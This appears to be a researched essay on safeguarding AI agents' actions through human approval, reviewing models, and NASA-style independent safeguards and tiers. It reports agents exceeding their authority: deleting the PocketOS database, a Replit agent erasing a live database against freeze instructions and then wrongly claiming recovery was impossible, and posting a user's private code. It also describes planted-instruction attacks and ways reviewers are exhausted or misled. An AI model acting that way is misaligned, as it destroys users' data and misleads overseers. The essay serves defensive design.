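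Anthropic found in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar span, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent that is editing code, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

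*Safety Nudges* (2026) summarises earlier research on computer security warnings, which found that people pay less and less attention to repeated warnings and become less likely to follow them, an effect called habituation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and understood them poorly. An agent's requests take more effort to understand than a phone app's, because an agent can ask to run a command the user has never seen before, while an app asks for something familiar, such as the camera.

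### Rules written to stop the prompts

Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", but programmers who write rules for their agents tend to choose "allow". By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules allowed a tool such as Python to run anything, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of staff allowed every command that begins with "python". One person had given standing permission to a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

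Timing probably explains much of the difference. Yan's participants set their rules before they had seen any prompts, while programmers usually write theirs after seeing dozens. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. A rule set for that reason isn't evidence that the user considered the risk.

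This is a problem for software that learns from past approvals. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the software could ask the user to confirm a rule covering only that person. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A tired user may well confirm the suggested rule by reflex too.

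Offering narrower permissions seems to change what people choose. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system whose "Always Allow" covers a tool only within stated limits. Participants picked it in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for an "Always Allow" that covered the whole tool. The system then let 41.9% of the agent's calls through without another prompt. The test was small, with 16 participants, and these figures measure convenience rather than harm prevented.

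Rules protect best when they settle the few worst cases outright. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes applying prohibitions first, then standing permissions, and sending a person only the actions that remain. A company could forbid its agents from deleting any live database, so an engineer who wants "customers-v1" gone would have to delete it by hand. That takes a few minutes on a rare task, and nobody has to make the decision in the middle of a run of harmless prompts.

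### Requests that look reasonable

An approval prompt usually shows a command rather than its effect. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

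Attackers can exploit both weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks that exhaust a reviewer with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. An agent might also drift into exploiting these weaknesses without an attacker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes monitoring whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it.

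Effort doesn't always help people find defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. They were checking finished work rather than granting permission, but an approver who carefully reads the wrong evidence can miss a problem in the same way.

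Human approval is therefore weakest when prompts are frequent, nearly all are harmless, and the dangerous one looks like the rest. Coding agents often meet all three conditions.

### Tests of better prompts

One could object that these studies show only that the prompts were bad, and that people would do better with fewer prompts, clearer descriptions or more time to think.

Showing people fewer prompts made no visible difference in Yan's study. People with model review saw ten prompts instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the overreach (46% versus 40%). Any benefit from fewer prompts should be larger over a long working day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated reviewers who get tired and found that asking them about too many actions can reduce safety. However, the reviewers were AI personas judging 125 actions, so the simulation shows only that the idea is coherent.

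Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation for an agent that attempts ten dangerous commands. With a gate that prompts for every command, a tired user who refuses 5% of the dangerous ones stops half a command on average. A more selective gate might show only six of the ten but keep the user fresh enough to refuse 17% of those, which stops about one. The selective gate stops twice as many but still lets about nine through. Reducing the number of prompts is worth doing, but people would also have to judge the remaining ones much better.

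Clearer displays have helped less than hoped so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned view of an agent's work, which helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, and people still approved much of the overreach. Users cannot tell from a description of an action whether the action belongs to the task. A prompt with the words "You did not ask for this" might work better, but the software would need a way to determine that this was true.

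Asking people to approve a plan before the agent acts looks more promising. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about how to build something rather than about safety, but they show that people read plans. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan. People's ability to stop a problematic action once it appeared did not improve as much, so a plan reduces the need for a last-minute gate without making the gate much stronger.

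Well-spaced checks can also help during a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should pause for confirmation by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The method assumes that people can correct an error and redo the work, so it can't determine when to pause before an irreversible action.

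To give users time to think, Yan proposes a short countdown during which they can cancel a reversible action, but did not test it. The action runs when the countdown ends, so a distracted user approves it by doing nothing. This reverses the fail-safe rule, which treats silence as a refusal.

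## A second AI model as the approver

Coding agents act too often for a person to judge every action, so their makers have begun giving the job to a second AI model. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often when a model reviews its requests. The model refused seven requests in 10,000 actions. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Codex's reviewer can refuse an action, while the one in Yan's experiment could only let it through or pass it to a person.

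A second model doesn't tire and reads every request it receives, but it may miss the same problems as the agent because both were trained on similar text, often by the same company. A misleading file may also fool both.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, each action goes through a fixed series of steps, which Anthropic's *permission modes* describes:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores rules broad enough to allow any code, such as one that permits every Python command.
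2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the reviewing model.
4. If the model refuses, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule that the action broke, and can look for a safer way to proceed.

The reviewing model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to approve, and the tool results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. A version given only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

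The reviewer must judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. One default rule blocks the agent from deleting a stored resource that it did not create and the user did not name. If a user asked only for a lower cloud bill, this rule should stop the agent from deleting the database "customers-v1". If the user then replied "yes, delete customers-v1", the reviewer could allow it, even though nobody had checked whether the company's website still reads from the database.

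Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer rereads the conversation for each check, so it can lose a limit if compaction removes the message that set it. Yue believes her instruction to OpenClaw was lost this way. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the refused action does not run, but the agent keeps working. Claude Code also denies an action if the reviewer returns no verdict, which is fail-safe.

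According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer sees more, including tool results and the agent's messages to the user. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. The extra information gives it a better chance of noticing that a "temporary" folder holds live data, but also exposes it to any hostile text the agent has read. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer is not a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its intent.

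### Published error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it had planted among its paid testers' prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and did as well late in a session as early on. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that reviewing models missed in this test and three others.

| Test of the reviewing model | Missed |
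| --- | --- |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of overreach (March 2026) | 17% |
| Codex, synthetic cases of overreach (April 2026) | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, 1,053 planted commands (August 2026) | 11% |
| Auto mode, synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research (August 2026) | 7% |

The August announcement gives no new figure for wrongly blocked actions, so the latest is still the 0.4% reported in March. Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that people had approved, though some of those refusals may have been correct.

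The 17% figure is the most relevant for ordinary work, despite the small sample and older reviewing model, because agents had actually attempted those actions. It also reflects any blind spots the agent and reviewer share. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

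Adding a person to auto mode would have helped little in the August test. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

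### A test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine work on computer systems, such as cleaning up leftover files. Each request makes the user's aim clear but does not specify exactly what to change, how far the change may reach or how much risk is acceptable. The researchers checked how auto mode handled 253 actions that changed something.

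Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% confidence interval, 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason was that 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer never receives. In the cleanup tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have blocked. When the usual command was unavailable in those tasks, agents often edited the files that record a system's state, so the safeguard covered one route but not another, as at Railway.

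Among the 160 actions it did see, the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. These cases were chosen to be hard, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewing model and added rules, so error rates in everyday use should now be much lower. But unclear instructions are common, and Anthropic's own review of misses found the same difficulty in working out how far a user's consent extends.

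### Tracing where each detail came from

Auto mode hides tool results from its reviewer, so if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that keeps the outside text but labels it by source. The system decides after the agent proposes an action and before anything runs.

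In the paper's example, the user wants an invoice paid into account B, but a line in the invoice reads "transfer to account C instead". The agent proposes paying C, which looks like an ordinary payment. PROVISO separates trusted information, such as the user's request and the company's policy, from everything the agent reads while working. Anything the agent writes after reading outside text also counts as outside information. Trusted information must authorise the operation and its target, while other details may come from either source. The invoice can therefore set the amount but not the recipient.

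An approver applying the same principle would flag the deletion of "customers-v1" if the agent had found the name in a list of databases and the user had asked only for lower costs. It would not catch the mistake if the user had named the wrong database.

PROVISO learns to apply this principle from examples. It converts each piece of text into numbers and adds a marker for its source. A small neural network then compares the proposed action with an alternative, usually a refusal. If p is the probability that the action is unsafe, refusing is the right choice with probability p and allowing it is right with probability 1 − p. The advantage of refusing is therefore

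p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the system should refuse when p is above one half. A company could set a lower threshold for deletions.

The researchers tested PROVISO on four tasks: detecting malicious add-ons, refusing harmful requests, blocking unsafe tool calls and resisting instructions planted in tool results. No existing defence beat it on both security and usefulness in any task. Its F1 score exceeded the best alternative's by 13.84 points for add-ons and 7.07 points for tool calls. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items the system flags.

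Yan and colleagues trained the system separately for each task, so a company would need labelled examples of its own agents' actions. A learned principle may also fail in an unusual case. For payments, a fixed rule that allows only recipients named by the user or already on file would be simpler and more dependable. In the test with planted instructions, PROVISO chose between two complete attempts that had already run in copies of the environment. A company cannot do this with a real bank transfer.

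### How often models make the same mistakes

A second model is an independent safeguard only if its errors are unrelated to the agent's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often on those questions, after the researchers accounted for accuracy. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

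An approver has only two possible answers, so the value of a second model depends on how often both models are wrong about the same case. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven developers. Each model decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

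This correlation plays much the same role as β, the share of failures with a common cause, in the formula for paired safeguards in munitions. If two models each have error rate Q and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

Q² + ρ × Q × (1 − Q)

The first term alone is the result for independent models. The table uses Kohli's correlation.

| Error rate of each model | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong with a correlation of 0.391 |
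| --- | --- | --- |
| 32.5%, the average in Kohli's test | 10.5% | 19.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.40% |

If both models are wrong 1% of the time, they fail together about 40 times as often as independent models would. The lower two rows assume that the correlation stays the same as models improve, which Kohli did not test. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

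Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives an example in which half of the initial answers are wrong and each check catches 70% of errors. After five checks, about 0.2% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the checks were independent, compared with 4.7% if the correlation between them were 0.3.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A gate that stops an action when any reviewer objects would let a single correct reviewer block a bad action, but it would also stop for every reviewer's false alarms.

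These models were answering questions rather than checking an agent, but *OSGuard* (2026) directly tested reviewers for agents that operate a computer's desktop. The best reviewer judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly, but when it supervised whole tasks, it reduced unsafe results only modestly and did not increase the number of tasks completed safely. The paper suggests that hazards arising from the computer's current state are hard for both the agent and the reviewer to recognise.

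### A different developer or different evidence

Using a different model reduces the overlap somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in their training seed, and an average of 0.24 between different models. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, two versions of the same model would both be wrong in 4.2% to 4.5% of cases, and two different models in 3.2%. That is still about three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

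*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a larger benefit. Researchers planted a set of defects, and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI missed different ones but together found them all. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single set of defects, and finding as many defects as possible is easier than doing so while avoiding false alarms.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested both abilities in ten recent models. Each reviewed 2,180 programs written by the ten models, half of them wrong. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. When shown a correct and a wrong program for the same request, no model judged both correctly in more than 19% of cases. Using a reviewer from a different developer mostly changed how strict the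 review was, without making the reviewer much better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

Giving the reviewer different evidence can help far more. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer who sees only the request and command cannot distinguish the two. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, even though the agent (GLM-5.3-Flash) and the reviewer (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna) came from different developers.

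The researchers' own system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there with the network off. It then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, and restores the snapshot if the reviewer refuses. Using Caper in Claude Code with the same two models cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. In a separate comparison outside Claude Code, the researchers varied what the same reviewing model saw.

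| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same as the first row, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With a prediction, the reviewer missed fewer harmful commands, but it needed real observations to recognise the harmless ones. The added time and cost were small, at about half a second per allowed command and 0.2 cents per task.

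Anthropic has also begun giving its reviewer more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Such changes account for most of the drop in the miss rate against Apollo Research's attacks, from 12% to 7%.

Giving the reviewer more evidence can also expose it to more hostile text. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, 19.03% of attacks using planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer. The reviewer therefore failed to stop nearly a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although OpenAI has since updated it. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the reviewer had few attacks to stop.

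Caper's method cannot rehearse what happens on another company's computers, a limit that matters for high-consequence actions. Its report would have shown the PocketOS deletion only as an attempted connection to Railway. The reviewer might have refused on that basis, but would have needed a response from Railway to learn that the disk held live data.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its testers' results suggest that these reviewers would need more information than the command alone, such as a list of the programs that use "customers-v1".

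## Spaceflight inhibits and deciding which agent actions to gate

A company can't put every agent action through a second model, two approvers and a 48-hour delay, so it has to decide which actions need which safeguards. NASA has a similar problem with equipment on crewed spacecraft, and it decides how many safeguards each piece needs based on how much harm it could do.

Many of these safeguards are inhibits. An inhibit is a break between an energy source and a hazardous function, such as an open switch between a battery and a thruster. If a circuit has three such switches in a row, all three must close before the thruster can fire.

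### More safeguards for worse harm

NASA's current safety requirements for the International Space Station, which date from 2019, sort hazards into three levels of severity.

| Severity | Examples of harm | What the design must withstand | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | A bruise, or the loss of an experiment | No set number of failures | Left to the maker's own practices |
| Critical | An injury that needs a flight surgeon's advice, or the loss of an uncrewed cargo ship | Any one failure or operator error | Two |
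| Catastrophic | A death, or the loss of the station or a vehicle that carries crew | Any two failures, two operator errors, or one of each | Three |

For glass, structures and pressure vessels, NASA accepts proven designs with large safety margins instead of counting safeguards, because a part such as a window can't easily have three independent safeguards against breaking. NASA still uses inhibits, and its *Standard for the Control of Catastrophic Hazards in Human-Rated Spacecraft Propulsion Systems* (2026) includes a section on those that guard against losing a spacecraft's bulk propellant.

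Under the station rules, designers count failures, whereas fuze designers must show that the probability of failure is below a set limit. Counting is easier to apply to AI agents, because nobody knows how often an agent will make a particular mistake, and the rate changes with each new model. Someone must still judge which failures are credible enough to count.

NASA's standard counts an operator's error the same as a broken part. If losing a database would be catastrophic for a company and an approver allows the wrong deletion, the data should survive that error and one more failure. PocketOS fell far short of this, because once its agent had found a token, no other safeguard protected the live volume from the agent.

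The safeguards must also be independent, which NASA defines to mean that no single credible failure, event or environment can remove more than one of them. Citibank's three approvers would count as one safeguard under this definition, because all three gave their approval based on the same mistaken belief about the software.

NASA also ranks types of safeguards. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then add automatic safety devices, then alarms, and finally procedures and training. A person's approval is a procedure, so it ranks last, while giving an agent a credential that cannot delete anything belongs in the first category.

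### Three switches on one timer

Astronauts sometimes release small satellites from the space station. Suppose one of these satellites has a thruster that could drive it back into the station. A collision could be catastrophic, so the satellite's designers put three open switches between the battery and the thruster. They also add a timer that closes all three once the satellite is clear.

NASA would count this as one inhibit, because a single fault in the timer could close every switch. Each switch needs its own timer, and no timer may start until the satellite has completely separated from the station. If a credible fault could start a timer early, the satellite also needs a way to return to a safe state. If returning to that state depends on a radio command, the station's crew must be able to send it.

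The same flaw is easy to miss in software. A company might require a special credential for deletions, hold each deletion for 48 hours and keep a separate backup. But if an administrator can issue the credential, cancel the hold and erase the backup with one click, the three measures count as only one safeguard.

### Monitoring the safeguards

An inhibit can fail without anyone noticing. If one of the satellite's switches sticks closed, nothing happens until the other two close. NASA therefore generally requires two of the three inhibits to be monitored for catastrophic hazards. For critical hazards, it does not normally require monitoring, but it considers it prudent to monitor one of the two inhibits.

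How often an inhibit must be monitored depends on how soon harm could follow its loss. If there would be more than 90 minutes to respond, a check once per orbit is normally enough. NASA can waive monitoring for inhibits that no crew member, ground controller or computer can remove. Few software gates would qualify for this waiver, because someone with the right account can usually switch them off.

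A monitor's reading must change if the monitor fails or loses its input, so that nobody takes a failed monitor's reading as evidence that the switch is safe. A company could apply this by having a program check every hour that the hold on deletions is still on, with a separate alarm that sounds if the program doesn't report. The check has to happen before anything goes wrong, because a deletion can finish before anyone can respond.

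### Published tiers for agent actions

Several published schemes sort agent actions in a similar way. *Authorization you build*, a set of slides from a UT Austin course, has five tiers based on consequence and reversibility. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three, called autonomous, notify and approve. The table compares them.

| UT Austin's tier | Examples | Default safeguard | Nearest AWS tier |
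| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Reading code or logs | Limited credentials | Autonomous |
| Reversible and local | Editing a working copy, running tests | A record of changes, and cleanup | Autonomous |
| Reversible and shared | Drafting a code change for others to see | Notify someone | Notify |
| Consequential outside the system | Sending an email, publishing a grade | A person approves the exact effect | Approve |
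| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a master key | Two people, or an emergency procedure | Approve |

These tiers mostly specify who must approve an action, whereas NASA specifies how many independent safeguards must be in place. The difference matters most in the top tier. Two people who read the same misleading summary would satisfy UT Austin's default, but NASA would count them as one safeguard. A stricter top tier would require three safeguards that no single mistake could defeat, and approval would be only one of them.

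AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway that the agent's calls pass through, rather than only listing them in a reference document. It also recommends that if a reviewer is unavailable, the request go to someone else or fall back to a safe default after a set time.

AWS also suggests showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, which is more questionable. Anthropic withholds that reasoning from its reviewing model because it could persuade the model, and human reviewers should at least see independent evidence before reading it.

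### Why sorting by command fails

The same command can be harmless on a test system and ruinous on a live one. Listing commands and assigning each one to a tier is the simplest way to build tiers, but it doesn't account for this difference.

In July 2025, SaaStr, which runs events for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent on Replit, an online coding service. On the ninth day, after repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a command that changes a database's structure. Developers routinely run such commands on test databases, but this one ran on the live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, according to UT Austin's slides.

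The agent then said that the data could not be recovered, but a restore worked. An agent can misjudge whether an action is reversible, so a gate should not sort actions by the agent's own description of them.

The gate needs to look up the target in a record that the agent cannot edit, then choose the tier based on both the command and the target. UT Austin also recommends separate credentials for different tiers. At SaaStr, one credential gave access to both the test and live databases. If the agent had held only a credential for the test database, its command would have failed on the live one even if the gate had assigned the command to the wrong tier.

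Another weakness of sorting actions one at a time is that small reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result. Suppose an agent is trying to cut a company's cloud bill. It shortens backup retention from 30 days to one day, reduces the hold on deleted databases from 48 hours to one hour, and deletes the database "customers-v1". Anyone can change the two settings back, and the deletion is reversible when the agent makes it, but two days later the database and all its backups are gone.

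NASA allows a string of commands sent from the ground to the space station to remove no more than one inhibit to a hazardous function. Ground controllers must also confirm that each command in the string succeeded before the next one runs.

For agents, a comparable rule would place any change that weakens a safeguard in the same tier as the worst action the safeguard prevents. Shortening the hold on a live database would then need the same approval as deleting the database. The rule would not catch an agent that makes 1,000 small, mistaken edits to customer records, because no single edit weakens a safeguard. A daily limit on the number of records an agent can change would at least contain the damage.

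### Can the agent judge when to ask?

Sorting actions would matter less if agents reliably asked before overstepping. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within what a user has authorised. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, contains 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's private code there.

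The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

These rates don't predict everyday overreach, because the researchers built the tasks around situations where agents had already gone wrong. But they counted only the kinds of overreach listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

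The most relevant result for tiers is a comparison of 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overreaching would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. NASA adds safeguards as the possible harm grows, but these agents were not clearly more careful about overreaching when it would cause direct harm.

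Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overreached less often (14.0% versus 21.6%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of work, but that doesn't prove asking caused it. The simulated user also refused every request to overreach. Yan found that real people often approve such requests, so asking would probably help less in practice.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models fail to ask when they should and whether they ask unnecessarily. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. Ten models chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse, and Pochampally compared their choices with the majority view of three computer science students. The table shows results for four of the models.

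| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The students all agreed on only about half of the scenarios, so some of these "errors" are reasonable disagreements. But every model often made both kinds of error.

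The models acted less often when an action could not be undone. Some pairs of scenarios were meant to differ only in reversibility, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. In these pairs, making the action irreversible reduced how often the models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes had a less consistent effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often overall, but in all 12 pairs that tested stakes, it acted just as often when they were higher.

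A model's judgement of a proposed action also did not reliably predict what it would do when it had the tools. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks, and every model asked for permission less often when carrying them out than when judging them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of judgements but asked in only 4.2% of tasks. The tasks did not mention permission or show the model the action, so it is unclear what caused the drop. But a working agent usually has to notice that it needs permission without being reminded.

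Clear rules greatly help an agent decide whether to ask before acting. When a written policy settled the question, the three models that Pochampally tested were right 97.3% to 100% of the time, and their only mistakes were unnecessary questions. A company should therefore write rules such as "ask before deleting any database", which add almost no burden. These tests were short, though, and an agent can lose an instruction during a long session.

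The form of the question also affects whether a model acts on the answer. When a model asked a simple permission question, a plain "yes" led it to act in 117 of 120 cases. When it asked about timing, the same answer led it to act only a third of the time. A gate should show the approver one question that "yes" or "no" fully answers.

Users' complaints suggest that failing to ask is the worse problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work, and found 6,623 instances. The table shows three of the 23 categories.

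| Complaint | Instances | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent went beyond the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have proceeded | 81 | 1.2% |

Mittal and colleagues warn that these counts do not show how common each failure is, since people choose what to post about. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a five-point scale. The users considered failing to ask both serious and hard to notice. A company that adjusts its gates in response to complaints may therefore remove too many prompts, because users see every needless question but may not notice a missing one. Needless questions also wear down the attention that approvers need for the important ones, an effect the ratings may not capture.

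An agent's willingness to ask before acting is useful, but it should not count as an independent safeguard in NASA's sense, because the error that causes a wrong action can also stop the agent from asking. If an agent tries to delete a live database because it thinks the database is a test one, it will also see no reason to ask.

### Sorting 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a day. If each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them all would take about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. Reviewing only the 50 most consequential would take 25 minutes.

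Fifty is a plausible number, since 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, 80 of this agent's actions would appear irreversible, and many of those would be harmless. But some of the 50 will need more than 30 seconds of review. If one would delete a live database and two people spend ten minutes each on it, the total rises to about 45 minutes.

The saving depends on picking the right 50. If the sorting rules wrongly skip one in 1,000 of the other 9,950 actions, about ten consequential actions a day go unreviewed. Checking 20 of the unreviewed actions at random each day would find one about every 50 days. A more effective check would be to search the logs for every action that changed a live system or moved money, and compare the results with the list of 50.

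The table assigns safeguards to three of the agent's actions. For this company, a bad edit to a draft is a marginal harm, a wrong payment is critical and losing a live database is catastrophic.

| Action | Safeguard | Meant to stop | Would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a draft | Version history that the agent cannot erase | Losing good text to a bad edit | A false statement that nobody notices |
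| Pay an invoice | A fixed rule that allows only bank details already on file | Payment to an attacker's account | False details that someone added to the file earlier |
| Pay an invoice | A person compares the amount with the order and the delivery record | A wrong amount, or a bill for goods that never arrived | An order that was itself a mistake |
| Delete a live database | An executor refuses if any program has used the database in the past 30 days | Deleting a database that is in regular use | A program that uses it once a year |
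| Delete a live database | The person who wants the deletion and the owner of the data both approve | A deletion nobody asked for, or the loss of records the company must keep | A mistaken belief that both people share |
| Delete a live database | The storage service blocks access for 48 hours before destroying anything | An error that comes to light when a program fails | An error that surfaces later, or a command that wipes the data without deleting the database |

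The agent can edit the draft without approval, and these edits may account for hundreds of the day's actions. This is reasonable only while the document remains a draft. Sending it to a customer is a separate action in a higher tier, so the agent's editing credential should not also let it send.

The two invoice safeguards work only if the agent cannot change the evidence they rely on. If it can edit suppliers' bank details, an instruction planted in an invoice could lead it to change those details and then request a payment that follows the rule. Changing a supplier's details therefore belongs in the same tier as paying the supplier. The sorting rule should also add up payments to each supplier, so that splitting a large bill does not keep it out of the 50.

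Each of the database's three safeguards can stop the deletion even if the other two fail. To keep them independent, the executor's check is a fixed rule that the approvers cannot override. If their approval unlocked the credential, the credential and the approval would count as one safeguard, like the three switches on one timer. All three safeguards also depend on the agent having no other credential that reaches the data.

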